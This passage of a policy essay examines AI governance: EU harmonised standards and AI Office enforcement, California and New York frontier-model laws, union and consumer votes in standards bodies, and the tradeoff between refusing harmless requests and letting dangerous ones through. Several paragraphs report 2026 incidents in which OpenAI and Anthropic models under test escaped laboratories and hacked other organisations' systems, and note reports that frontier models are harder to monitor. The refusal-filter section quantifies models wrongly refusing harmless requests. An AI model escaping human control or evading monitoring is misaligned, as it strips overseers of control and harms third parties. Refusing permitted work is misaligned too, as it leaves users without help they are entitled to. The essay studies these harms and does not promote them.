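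In October 2016 the Court held that it could interpret the standard because it formed part of EU law, even though a private body had written it. The Commission had requested the standard and supervised its development to implement a directive, and publication in the Official Journal gave it legal effects. If a developer and the AI Office disagreed about the meaning of a harmonised AI standard, the Court would have the final say, rather than the developer or the committee that wrote the standard.

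The second case was about access to such texts, which European standards bodies normally sell. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' copyright, and a lower court agreed. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overruled them, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure. It reasoned that the standards were part of EU law, as *James Elliott* had established, so people needed to be able to find out what they required, for instance to check whether a toy complied.

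The judgment annulled the Commission's refusal in that case, but it did not abolish copyright in standards or make every technical standard public. It applies to harmonised standards because of their role in EU law. An international standard that has not been harmonised, such as one that might develop from NIST's drafts, can stay behind a paywall. Free access also comes only after the text is finished, so parents and patients can read the standard but have no vote on what it says.

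### The first four months of European enforcement

The AI Office gained its powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. A regulation on how it conducts evaluations and fining proceedings came into force eight days later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties. Mätzler's firm represents model providers before the Office and had found it very cooperative until then.

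The first real dispute concerns the summer's security incidents, which involved OpenAI at Hugging Face and Anthropic at three other organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but officials found these insufficient and sent formal requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays this account from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

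Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its exclusion for research before release may apply, because both companies' models were undergoing tests. The Commission can argue that it does not, because its guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. If the exclusion applies, the Act has a serious gap, because a model that breaks out of a laboratory can damage another company's systems before it is on the market.

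In November the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). There had been no fine or recall under the model rules.

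The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). When the Commission proposed the delay, it tied the start date to the readiness of harmonised standards, so slow work in private committees helped to hold up the rules. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original date, although models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

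### California, New York and the question of a federal override

The United States has no equivalent federal statute, but several states have acted. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's version.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
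| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| **Who has the main duties** | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Much the same group |
| **What they publish** | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same |
| **When they report a serious incident** | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
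| **Who receives the report** | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **Power to block a release** | None | None |

New York's version sets stricter deadlines and creates a specialist office. The bill its legislature first passed went much further and would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but negotiators removed that provision. Both states' laws now mostly require developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and tell the truth about it.

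California's legislators defined a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They left each developer to decide in its own framework how likely such an incident can be before it has to hold a model back, much as developers do under the European code. The fines are small for companies of this size, so publicity and lawsuits may worry them more.

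Congress could pre-empt these laws by replacing them with a federal one, but it had not done so by late 2026. In *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (Axios, September 2026), Altman said he had expected Congress to create a "basic framework" after his 2023 testimony, and that it never arrived. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

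The leading companies want different things from Congress. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presents OpenAI's view that the laws in California, New York and Illinois are the groundwork for a national standard. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own proposal, and even then it would limit the override to specific functions such as testing for catastrophic risks. A weak federal law that overrode state laws would leave the public worse protected than no federal law, so what the law contains matters more than whether Congress passes one.

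Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda in January. President Trump can still veto a bill, so a strict federal regulator is unlikely any time soon.

### Slow, short of experts and open to pressure

Critics of regulation have a strong case on speed. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until more than five years later. Amodei accepts that legislation is slow and warns that a rigid list of requirements can go badly wrong. Anthropic learned from its own voluntary policy that low-value requirements can take up most of the compliance effort while the largest risks turn out to be missing from the list.

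Legislators can reduce this problem by keeping the statute general and letting a regulator update the technical detail. The European code took less than a year to write, and the AI Office sent its first formal questions three weeks after gaining its powers. Investigations are still slow. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the Commission opened cases against large online platforms within months, but Christoph notes that none of those early cases produced a fine in the first year. A penalty that arrives a year later can deter future offences, but it won't prevent a dangerous model from causing harm in the meantime.

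David Sacks, an American technology investor, fears that a regulator would delay new models. In an argument with Amodei reported by Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he compared a regulator to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that models would wait for approval while China, which would not accept the same constraints, moved ahead. This objection applies to a system in which every release needs a permit, but much less to the European system, where a company can release a model without waiting for official approval. Under Amodei's plan, the delay would depend on whether lawmakers required a new evaluation for each release or regular reviews of the developer.

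The AI Office is short of experts. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom only 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

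The Commission has sought outside experts for the knowledge it lacks. In June it appointed a panel of 60 independent scientists, most of them academics, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. They can carry out evaluations for the AI Office and alert it to systemic risks. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Part-time advisers can explain a strange test result, but the AI Office still needs permanent staff to read every company's reports.

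The shortage does most harm in verification, according to an open letter to EU leaders summarised by Uuk. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, warn that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers report about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Without that capacity, a regulator that can impose large fines may still have to rely on the developer's word.

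Political pressure is harder to remedy than a shortage of staff. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Any fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would carry the same risk of retaliation. The commissioners who decide these cases are also responsible for trade and for the growth of Europe's AI industry, so they may have reasons other than safety to settle.

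In the United States, Gadinis's warning about presidential pressure on a regulator applies to Amodei's proposal, which would let the agency block models. Anthropic's suggested safeguards would help, especially the requirements to treat equally capable models alike and to prove a violation in court. Politics also played a role in June 2026, when the government intervened over Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without an AI statute. A statute would have given both companies a rule to cite and a clearer way to challenge officials who departed from it. State laws add some protection because a president cannot dismiss California's attorney general.

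These safeguards mostly protect developers from a regulator that does too much. The European procedure similarly gives a company the right to see the file and answer preliminary findings before it is fined. A regulator can also fail by doing nothing, and then no company has any reason to go to court. Anthropic's plan would partly remedy this by having the independent evaluator publish its review, so anyone could see if officials had ignored a warning. The AI Office could do something similar by publishing its reasons whenever it closes an inquiry without acting.

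## The case for giving workers and users a vote

Supporters of a vote for workers and users argue that people who bear a risk should help decide how much of it is acceptable. Publishing an evaluator's warning would let people see that officials had ignored it, but would not let them change the standard. Supporters want unions and consumer groups to hold enough votes to block any standard they jointly oppose, though they don't expect workers such as nurses to write cybersecurity tests.

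### What people at risk know, and why consultation may not be enough

Workers and users see how a model's failures affect people outside the developer's laboratory. Suppose a hospital buys an assistant that summarises patients' notes. The developer can measure how often the summaries are wrong, but the nurses may know that nobody has time to check them on a night shift, which makes any errors far more dangerous.

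In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), Natalia Giorgi, who works on standards at the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), asks practical questions about software that seems to have discriminated against someone: "Who gets the data? Is there a report? Who reads the report?" A developer could pass a test for biased output without being able to answer any of these questions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties similarly told the same campaign group that a company can complete every step a standard requires for finding bias, and the harm may still be there.

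Supporters also make an argument about legitimacy that would hold even if the companies knew everything the nurses know. Galvagna (2023) argued in *Inclusive AI governance*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. Giorgi is blunter: "you can't give [decisions about] fundamental rights to private organisations."

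Consultation does little to meet either argument for a vote, because a committee can hear a union's comment and still adopt the text unchanged. If the committee needs the union's vote, it has to amend the text or persuade the union that the comment was wrong. A union that can block a draft may rarely need to, since the drafters will ask what it would accept before they finish.

European unions want more than seats, however. An ETUC (2024) resolution called for stronger participation rights at no cost to unions, and for a "limit to standardisation" that would keep social issues and fundamental rights out of standards altogether. Social Europe's *Democracy must set the standard* combines the same two demands, using the slogan "No standardisation without representation!" while arguing that unions and employers should remain free to settle questions about workplace technology through collective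 bargaining. The demands are in tension, because a union that wins a vote on a standard for monitoring staff, for example, has partly accepted that a standards committee may decide the matter.

The consumer groups concentrate on reforming the system. ANEC represents consumers in standards work, and BEUC is the federation of European consumer organisations. Their *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) calls European standardisation "ill-equipped" to deal with the risks AI poses to consumers. ANEC has since asked for a stronger role, more money and more influence for bodies that represent consumers and workers.

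American unions have mostly had to rely on agreements with companies. In December 2023 Microsoft agreed with the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, to brief labour leaders on AI and take workers' views into account as it developed the technology. The agreement lets unions report problems before a product is finished, but Microsoft still decides what to build and when to release it.

### What unions and consumer groups can do in European standardisation

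CEN and CENELEC, the two private bodies that write most European standards, have 34 national members, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. Experts draft a standard in a working group, the public comments on it, and the national members vote. Companies, unions and consumer groups have no direct vote at the European level, so they have to persuade a national body, whose committee decides the country's position.

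EU law gives special access to four organisations, known as Annex III organisations after the part of the regulation that sets their criteria. ETUC represents workers, ANEC consumers, ECOS environmental groups and Small Business Standards small firms. CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026) sets out their rights, which stop short of a vote at every stage:

| Stage | What ETUC or ANEC can do | Who decides |
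|---|---|---|
| **Drafting in a working group** | Take part as an expert, with the same rights as other experts | The group, by consensus |
| **Technical committee** | Attend as an observer and read working documents | National delegations |
| **Public enquiry** | Comment, and file a favourable or unfavourable opinion | National bodies vote |
| **Formal vote** | Comment and file another opinion | National bodies vote |

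Only these four organisations have the right to give an opinion. Every national body can see the opinion while the ballot is open, but it does not count towards the result. In the same slides, ETUC's staff call the opinion "nice to have" but with "limited teeth", and say they seldom use it.

They have the most influence during drafting, when they can change the text by argument before anyone votes. Civil-society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference in the working groups on AI. Small Business Standards leads the group responsible for risk management, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. When the committee circulated a draft on managing bias in March 2026, ETUC proposed extra guidance within the five weeks allowed, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*.

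Money limits how often they can do this. ETUC has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff for standards of every kind, including hairdressers' gloves and wind turbines, and 14 to 17 experts on technical committees. It joins a committee only if the work directly affects workers, it has a suitable expert and it can afford to stay for several years. ETUC calls the system "pay to play" because companies, unlike unions, recover their costs by selling products that meet the standard. ETUC could in theory seek votes through the 34 national bodies, but it doesn't have enough experts to send one to each.

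On average, the EU gives ETUC €366,000 a year for all its standards work and ANEC €1.37 million, according to the European Commission, whose evaluation found that this money mostly offsets their costs. That may be true of the work they do now, but those costs exclude work on committees they could not afford to join.

Access is weaker still at the international level, where Annex III organisations have no automatic right to attend. This matters because more than a third of the AI standards that CEN and CENELEC had in development in 2024 closely resembled texts from the international bodies ISO and IEC. Large technology companies pushed to use one of these texts, ISO/IEC 42001, as the European standard for managing AI quality. The Commission ruled it unsuitable because ISO had defined risk as risk to the organisation using the system, whereas the AI Act is about risk to people's health, safety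 and rights. An expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody had challenged the definition at the international level. Supporters of a vote can cite this as a case where a committee without the affected people missed something basic, though the Commission resolved it by using its power to refuse a standard.

### Who sits on JTC 21

JTC 21, the European committee on AI, is writing standards for high-risk systems, while general-purpose models still come under the code of practice. Its membership is nevertheless the best available evidence of who would take part if the Commission asked the same standards bodies to write one for general-purpose models.

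CEN and CENELEC do not publish JTC 21's membership, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added people whom others described as taking part, and checked some other online sources. It found 143 people, of whom 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9 per cent) from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list.

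Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every person's membership, and some members don't mention the committee online. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, so the search probably missed at least a quarter of them. The group saw no reason to think the missing experts differed from those it found. But a consultant who sells advice on AI standards has more reason to advertise a seat on the committee than a civil servant does, so the search could have overstated the share of members from business.

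According to the Commission, a survey that JTC 21's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025 showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This seems to contradict Corporate Europe Observatory's count, in which 45 per cent of people worked for neither a corporation nor a consultancy. But if the survey counted many consultants as independents, it could have reached a majority with much the same people. Outsiders can't check, because the results are on a platform that only participants can open.

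Who pays a consultant therefore matters, but JTC 21's rules do not require consultants to disclose this publicly. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made much the same point, as if they had reached a consensus. "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager," the expert said. That is one anonymous account, but Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for BEUC, had also seen experts from different countries defend the same company's comment.

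The national committees matter more because they decide how their countries vote. Some of them also publish their members, so the figures for these committees are better evidence than the LinkedIn search. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, civil society made up 4 per cent of the French AI committee and had two of the 89 members of the British one. Industry held 30 of the 52 places on the Dutch committee.

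The Commission accepts that industry has a central role and defends it on the grounds that translating a law into technical specifications takes technical experts, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. It also rejected a proposal to apply the rules for its own expert groups, because those rules ban conflicts of interest and would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. This is a fair objection to a ban, but publishing each expert's employer and clients would not exclude anyone.

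Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint about the process to the European Ombudsman. The ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. The ombudsman concluded that the Commission properly reviews the content of standards and is working to involve civil society more, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open. The decision concerns the Commission's conduct, not whether unions should have a vote.

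### Six of 14 seats in California

California's SB 53 reserves seats for workers and the public on the consortium that is to design CalCompute, a computing cluster. The law provides for the cluster alongside its duties on AI developers. The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, presents the cluster as a public alternative to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which dominate the supply of computing power for advanced AI.

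The consortium has 14 seats, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three representatives of labour organisations with members affected by AI. Three more seats go to stakeholder groups, which may include ethicists and consumer-rights advocates. The state's Secretary of Government Operations appoints the other eight members, four from universities and national laboratories and four experts in technology.

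Labour and public-interest members hold six of the consortium's seats, a far larger share than civil society has on any of the European committees. But if the consortium decides by simple majority, the secretary's eight appointees could always outvote them. The consortium's task is to give the legislature a plan for the cluster by 1 January 2027, including who may use it and on what terms, but it does not set a safety standard for companies.

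The consortium does not appear to have met. The provision takes effect only when the legislature funds it, and no appropriation has been recorded. CalCompute is therefore evidence that legislators will write labour seats into an AI law, but not yet of what people in those seats can achieve.

### Equal votes on factory safety in Bangladesh

Other industries have given affected people much more power, and for longer. On 23 April 2013, cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories. Workers saw the cracks and were afraid to go in, but they had no power to act on the danger, and managers ordered them back the next morning. The building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people.

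Within weeks, two global union federations and a group of clothing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined. Unions and companies had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, up to three each, and the International Labour Organization provided a neutral chair. The committee tried to reach consensus and otherwise decided by majority, so the companies could not outvote the unions on their own. Either side could take a dispute to binding arbitration and then ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the award.

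Independent engineers inspected more than 1,600 factories and published their findings. After five years, factories had fixed about 85 per cent of the hazards found in the first inspections. Brands had to stop buying from a factory that refused to make repairs, and had to make sure that suppliers could afford them. The unions took two brands to arbitration, accusing them of failing to do this. Both settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at more than 150 factories.

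It is harder to show that the equal vote produced the repairs. Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies ran a rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, without unions as equal parties. It reported that its factories had completed 93 per cent of their repairs by the end of 2018. The Alliance covered fewer factories, and some belonged to both programmes, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that inspections and the threat of losing customers prompted many of the repairs. The unions' equal position gave them a way to penalise brands that broke their promises, which signatories of the White House Accord do not face.

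The Bangladesh agreement also had serious failures. Most factories missed their repair deadlines, often by years. The factory owners had to do the work but had no seats on the steering committee. They and the government came to resent the foreign-led inspectorate. After a long court case, a new national body took over the inspections in 2020. Factory owners, brands and unions share its board equally, so the unions' share fell from half to a third. An AI standard that gave votes to workers and users but left out the hospitals and banks that would have to apply it could provoke similar resistance.

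### Three chambers in the Forest Stewardship Council

The Forest Stewardship Council, founded in 1993, certifies wood from responsibly managed forests. Its members sit in an economic, environmental or social chamber, and the social chamber includes unions and Indigenous peoples' organisations. Each chamber has a third of the votes, however many members it has, and splits them equally between members from richer and poorer countries. A motion needs a majority in every chamber, so timber companies cannot win a vote by recruiting more members. Similar rules for AI standards would answer the complaint that large technology companies fill European committees with their own people.

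Studies of forest certification have found mixed results. Daniela Miteva and colleagues (2015) compared villages near certified and uncertified logging areas in Indonesia and found that certification had reduced deforestation by about five percentage points between 2000 and 2008. Allen Blackman and colleagues (2018) could not detect any effect on deforestation in Mexico. The most relevant study for workers, by Paolo Cerutti and colleagues (2014), found better living and working conditions in certified logging concessions in the Congo Basin than in uncertified ones. Companies that seek certification may have been better employers already, so the voting rule may not explain the whole difference.

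The council has also had trouble putting votes into practice. In 2014 its members passed a motion, with support from all three chambers, to protect the core of the world's remaining intact forests. They then argued for years about how to apply it. Greenpeace International, a founding member, let its membership lapse in 2018, saying the council was not protecting forests consistently. An AI developer could similarly accept a rule against models that manipulate children, then dispute for years what counts as manipulation.

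### Independent review at ICANN

ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, has tried votes for users and a right to challenge decisions. In 2000 it let internet users around the world elect five directors. About 34,000 people voted, a tiny fraction of those online, and ICANN abandoned the elections soon after. Today the organisations that represent individual users choose one of its 16 voting directors.

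The right to challenge ICANN's decisions has lasted longer. Anyone materially harmed by a decision can ask an independent panel to rule on whether ICANN broke its own articles or bylaws. In 2010 a panel ruled against the board for rejecting the .xxx domain, but held that its ruling was only advisory. The board approved the domain the following year. In 2016 new bylaws made these rulings binding and let ICANN's main constituencies, acting together, reject its budget or remove the board.

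A dispute over .org, the domain that many charities use, shows how review can help after a consultation has failed. In 2019 ICANN asked for comments on ending the limits on .org prices. It received more than 3,000, the great majority opposed, and ended the limits anyway. Namecheap, a company that sells domain names, challenged the decision before a review panel. In December 2022 the panel ruled that ICANN had broken its own commitments, including those on openness, but it did not itself restore the limits, which had ended more than three years earlier.

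An ordinary charity could hardly have paid for that case, and most claimants have been domain-name companies. The panels also review whether ICANN followed its rules, not whether its policies are wise. A similar procedure for AI would help users only if a consumer group could bring a case on their behalf, someone paid the group's lawyers, and the panel could suspend the disputed decision while it considered the complaint.

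### Cost, expertise, delay and who speaks for users

Cost is the easiest of the usual objections to a vote to answer. The brands paid for the Bangladesh inspections according to how much clothing they bought, up to $500,000 a year each, and unions still had half the votes. A levy on frontier developers could pay for union and consumer experts in the same way, as long as the developers could not choose the experts or withhold the money. ETUC's *Trade unions and the world of standardisation* sets out a plan for member unions to seek support from national authorities instead, which would leave the unions dependent on 34 separate budgets.

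The Commission's point about expertise is stronger. Few union officials could judge a test of whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, and those who couldn't might vote to reject a good test or accept a useless one. Supporters reply that voters can hire experts, as company boards do. In Bangladesh, union representatives helped to govern a programme in which engineers calculated how much weight a column could bear, and the representatives could insist that a brand act on the engineers' findings. Consumer groups are also training their own people. ANEC has set up an AI task force with nine members from eight countries, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), though it needed money from a charitable fund to set it up.

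Giving more people a veto usually slows decisions, as the forest council's experience suggests. But JTC 21 was late even though unions had no veto. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 alone held up work on quality management for more than a year, and some people involved suspected that large companies welcomed the delay. The committee has since set strict time limits on resolving comments, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). A body with worker and user votes could set similar limits. It could also reserve those votes for the list of harms and the acceptable level of each, and let technical staff update the tests between ballots. But a new kind of cyberattack might emerge before the next ballot, so someone would need the power to tighten a test at once and seek approval later.

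The strongest objection is that the representatives may not represent the people affected. Most European workers do not belong to a union, and few consumers have heard of ANEC or voted for its officers. ICANN's election suggests that few users would take part in a direct vote, and a well-organised company or government could bring out its own supporters. Workers and users may also want different things. A union might resist an assistant that would make patients safer but threaten its members' jobs.

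Supporters can answer that company delegates represent the public even less, and that union members can at least vote their leaders out. That justifies giving unions some votes, but not treating them as representatives of everyone who uses a model. The forest council keeps different interests in separate chambers so that no single organisation speaks for all of them. An AI body could do the same for workers and users, and choose some user members by lot. This would still leave out people who are harmed by a model but never use it, unless they also had seats.

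## Is the meaning of safety a technical question?

Giving workers and users a vote on the list of harms, while engineers run the tests, assumes that choosing harms and testing for them are separate jobs. Some people think experts can do both, because specialists can find out whether a model is safe by measuring it, much as engineers find out what load a bridge will carry. Others accept the measurements but think it is a political decision which harms to include and how much harm to tolerate.

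President Trump leaned towards the experts when he signed the White House Accord. He told reporters that the models are "very complex" and that it is hard to bring in somebody from outside to examine them, according to Duball. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, told the BBC in December 2026 that companies cannot keep acting as though they alone decide what happens. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted independent technical experts on the board of his proposed standards body in July, but in December he said that some questions cannot be left to technologists alone. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) relays both December remarks.

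### Four lists of harms

Hassabis was speaking about the Dumfries House Principles, named after the Scottish house where King Charles met AI leaders in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts discussions on international affairs, developed the text in confidential talks and published it on 4 December. Contributors came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from government, universities and civil society.

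The ten principles include human accountability "where stakes are ultimate", fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens, and AI that is "safe, honest, and transparent by design". Each has practical implications, such as that people should be able to appeal to a human being about the most consequential decisions in health, justice, education and security.

LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* follows the BBC in calling the companies signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes them only as participants and says the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system"; no one checks compliance.

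The table compares these principles with the Accord, the safety chapter of the EU code and the published descriptions of the NIST consortium's six task groups. The Dumfries column covers the ten headings and the practical implications that Politico reported. A dash means the harm is not named there.

| Harm | White House Accord | EU code, safety chapter | NIST task groups | Dumfries House Principles |
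|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyberattacks** | Named | Every signatory must examine it | — | — |
| **Chemical and biological weapons** | Named | Every signatory must examine it | One group | — |
| **Models escaping human control** | Alignment and unintended hacking | Every signatory must examine it | — | Human accountability where stakes are highest |
| **Manipulation** | — | Must examine it where it targets large populations or powerful decision-makers | Misinformation, in one group | Protection for children and vulnerable adults |
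| **Discrimination** | — | An example to consider | One group covers bias | Fair sharing of burdens; bias not named |
| **Leaks of personal data** | — | An example to consider | Part of the group on bias | — |
| **Damage to the environment** | — | An example to consider | — | Named |
| **No human to appeal to** | — | — | — | Named for the most consequential decisions |
| **Lost or worse jobs** | — | — | — | "Fulfilling work" as an aim |
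| **Monitoring or dismissal of staff by software** | — | — | — | — |
| **Refusal of harmless requests** | — | — | — | — |

Harms that could kill many people at once have the firmest place in the documents that developers are supposed to act on. This priority is defensible, and most workers and users probably share it. The Accord also leaves room for other risks, because it presents cyber, biological and chemical threats as examples.

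The standards deal less well with harms that reach people one at a time. For example, a warehouse company might use a general-purpose model to read staff messages and score each worker's loyalty, and managers might then dismiss the people with the lowest scores. The model's developer could satisfy the Accord without considering this use. A signatory to the EU code might count it among risks to fundamental rights, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects fair working conditions, but the code does not name it and covers only very large-scale risks. The Dumfries heading on work describes an opportunity, so an employer could hardly breach it.

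People who live near data centres are in a similar position. The Accord came out of a meeting held to address Americans' fears about AI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that data centres have provoked opposition from both parties' supporters, but none of the Accord's four layers of control deals with data centres. The Dumfries text does acknowledge the backlash and warns that building without community engagement may be unsustainable.

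### What the renamed institutes now cover

Governments have also changed their lists of risks. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would also start a team with the Home Office on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse. The change therefore added some harms to ordinary users to the institute's work and removed others.

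The institute's name also doesn't fully describe its work. Its December 2025 report included a survey in which about a third of British respondents had used AI for emotional support or company, which few people would consider a security issue.

The American change in 2025 was sharper. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation, and directed the renamed centre towards "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A month later the administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its general guide to managing AI risk. When NIST dropped "safety" from its consortium's name in May 2026, it said the group would focus on "AI measurement, innovation and adoption", according to MLex's *US NIST renames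 AI consortium and seeks new members* (2026).

The words "super intelligence" in the American centre's current name probably matter much less. Mascellino reported that Trump ordered federal agencies on the day of the Accord to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". It therefore covers ordinary chatbots as well as machines far more capable than people.

Lutnick and the British ministers justified the earlier changes by citing their priorities, not a test showing that biased models had become rare or harmless. That supports the view that choosing which harms count is political, but it creates a difficulty for people who hold that view and dislike the result. If elected governments should make that choice, they may choose a shorter list. Critics can still object that the governments made these changes by announcement, without a legislative vote or a hearing for the people affected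 by the harms they dropped from the list.

### Ten dangerous answers or fifty

People who agreed on the list would still have to decide how much harm to allow. Suppose a model receives 100 million requests a day, 1,000 of them dangerous, and its developer can choose between two settings for the filter that refuses dangerous requests. Setting A misses 1 per cent of the dangerous requests and wrongly refuses 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones, while setting B misses 5 per cent and wrongly refuses 0.05 per cent.

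| Each day | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous requests that get through** | About 10 | About 50 |
| **Harmless requests refused** | About 500,000 | About 50,000 |
| **Refusals that stop a dangerous request** | About 1 in 500 | About 1 in 54 |

Every figure in the table comes from measurement, and measurement can rule out some choices. A third setting that missed 5 per cent and refused 0.5 per cent would be worse than A, which would stop more dangerous requests with the same number of wrongful refusals. But A and B are each better in one respect, and the figures cannot show which respect matters more.

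Moving from B to A stops 40 more dangerous requests but refuses 450,000 more harmless ones, or 11,250 for each dangerous request stopped. If a wrongful refusal wastes two minutes, users lose 375 hours for each dangerous request stopped. That would be well worth it if a typical dangerous request led to a poisoning. If only one in 1,000 led to a serious injury, users would lose 375,000 hours for each injury prevented, and some people would prefer B.

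Better evidence about consequences could reduce disagreement about what counts as safe. But two people who accepted all the same evidence might still disagree, partly because refusals and answers harm different people. A nurse who asks about overdoses, or a security engineer who asks about malicious code, will be refused far more often than the average user. People harmed because the model answered a dangerous request may never have used it.

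The developer also decided what "dangerous" meant before counting the requests. If its definition included requests to rank employees by their private messages, there would be more than 1,000 dangerous requests, and both filters would need new tests.

Each company that signed the Accord will face decisions like this when it writes its own minimum standards, which Stan says are due by the end of January. A company can call its model safe whether it picks A or B.

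### Measuring a risk and accepting it

Researchers who studied nuclear power and other hazardous technologies met the same problem decades ago. In their 1981 book *Acceptable Risk*, Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues argued that people accept options, not risks in isolation. Each option brings benefits and costs along with its risk, and whether people should accept it depends on the alternatives. Fifty dangerous answers a day might be tolerable if the only alternative were A, but intolerable if a better filter were available at little cost.

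Someone therefore has to decide which alternatives to consider. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes wider use of "Know Your Customer" checks, in which a company verifies who its customers are. A developer could then give verified security engineers the lenient filter and everyone else the strict one. This might do better than both A and B on the figures above. But users would lose some privacy by handing over proof of identity, and a table of refusals would not show that loss.

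Fischhoff and colleagues examined the main ways of deciding how safe is safe enough, and all of them have equivalents in AI:

- **Professional judgement.** Specialists choose a limit from experience. AI developers do this when they write their own acceptance criteria. They may know a great deal about the filter, but that does not tell them how many refusals a nurse should put up with.
- **Comparison with risks people already live with.** A developer might argue that a model is acceptable if it gives an attacker little more help than a search engine. This is practical, but it treats the existing level of risk as acceptable.
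- **Formal analysis.** An analyst converts all the consequences into a common unit, as the calculation in hours began to do. The assumptions are then open to criticism, but somebody still has to decide how many hours an injury is worth.

The book concluded that none of these methods is free of values, and that choosing a method partly determines who has power over the result.

The best reply from the technical side is that experts can measure values too. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer what risks society accepts from accident and economic statistics. He estimated that people tolerate about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from imposed ones with similar benefits. In 1978 Fischhoff and colleagues instead asked members of a civic group in Oregon to rate 30 activities and technologies, and the members considered the existing risk of many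 of them too high. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but the result exposes a weakness in Starr's method. People may put up with a risk they cannot reduce without accepting it, as the garment workers did when they were ordered into the cracked Rana Plaza building.

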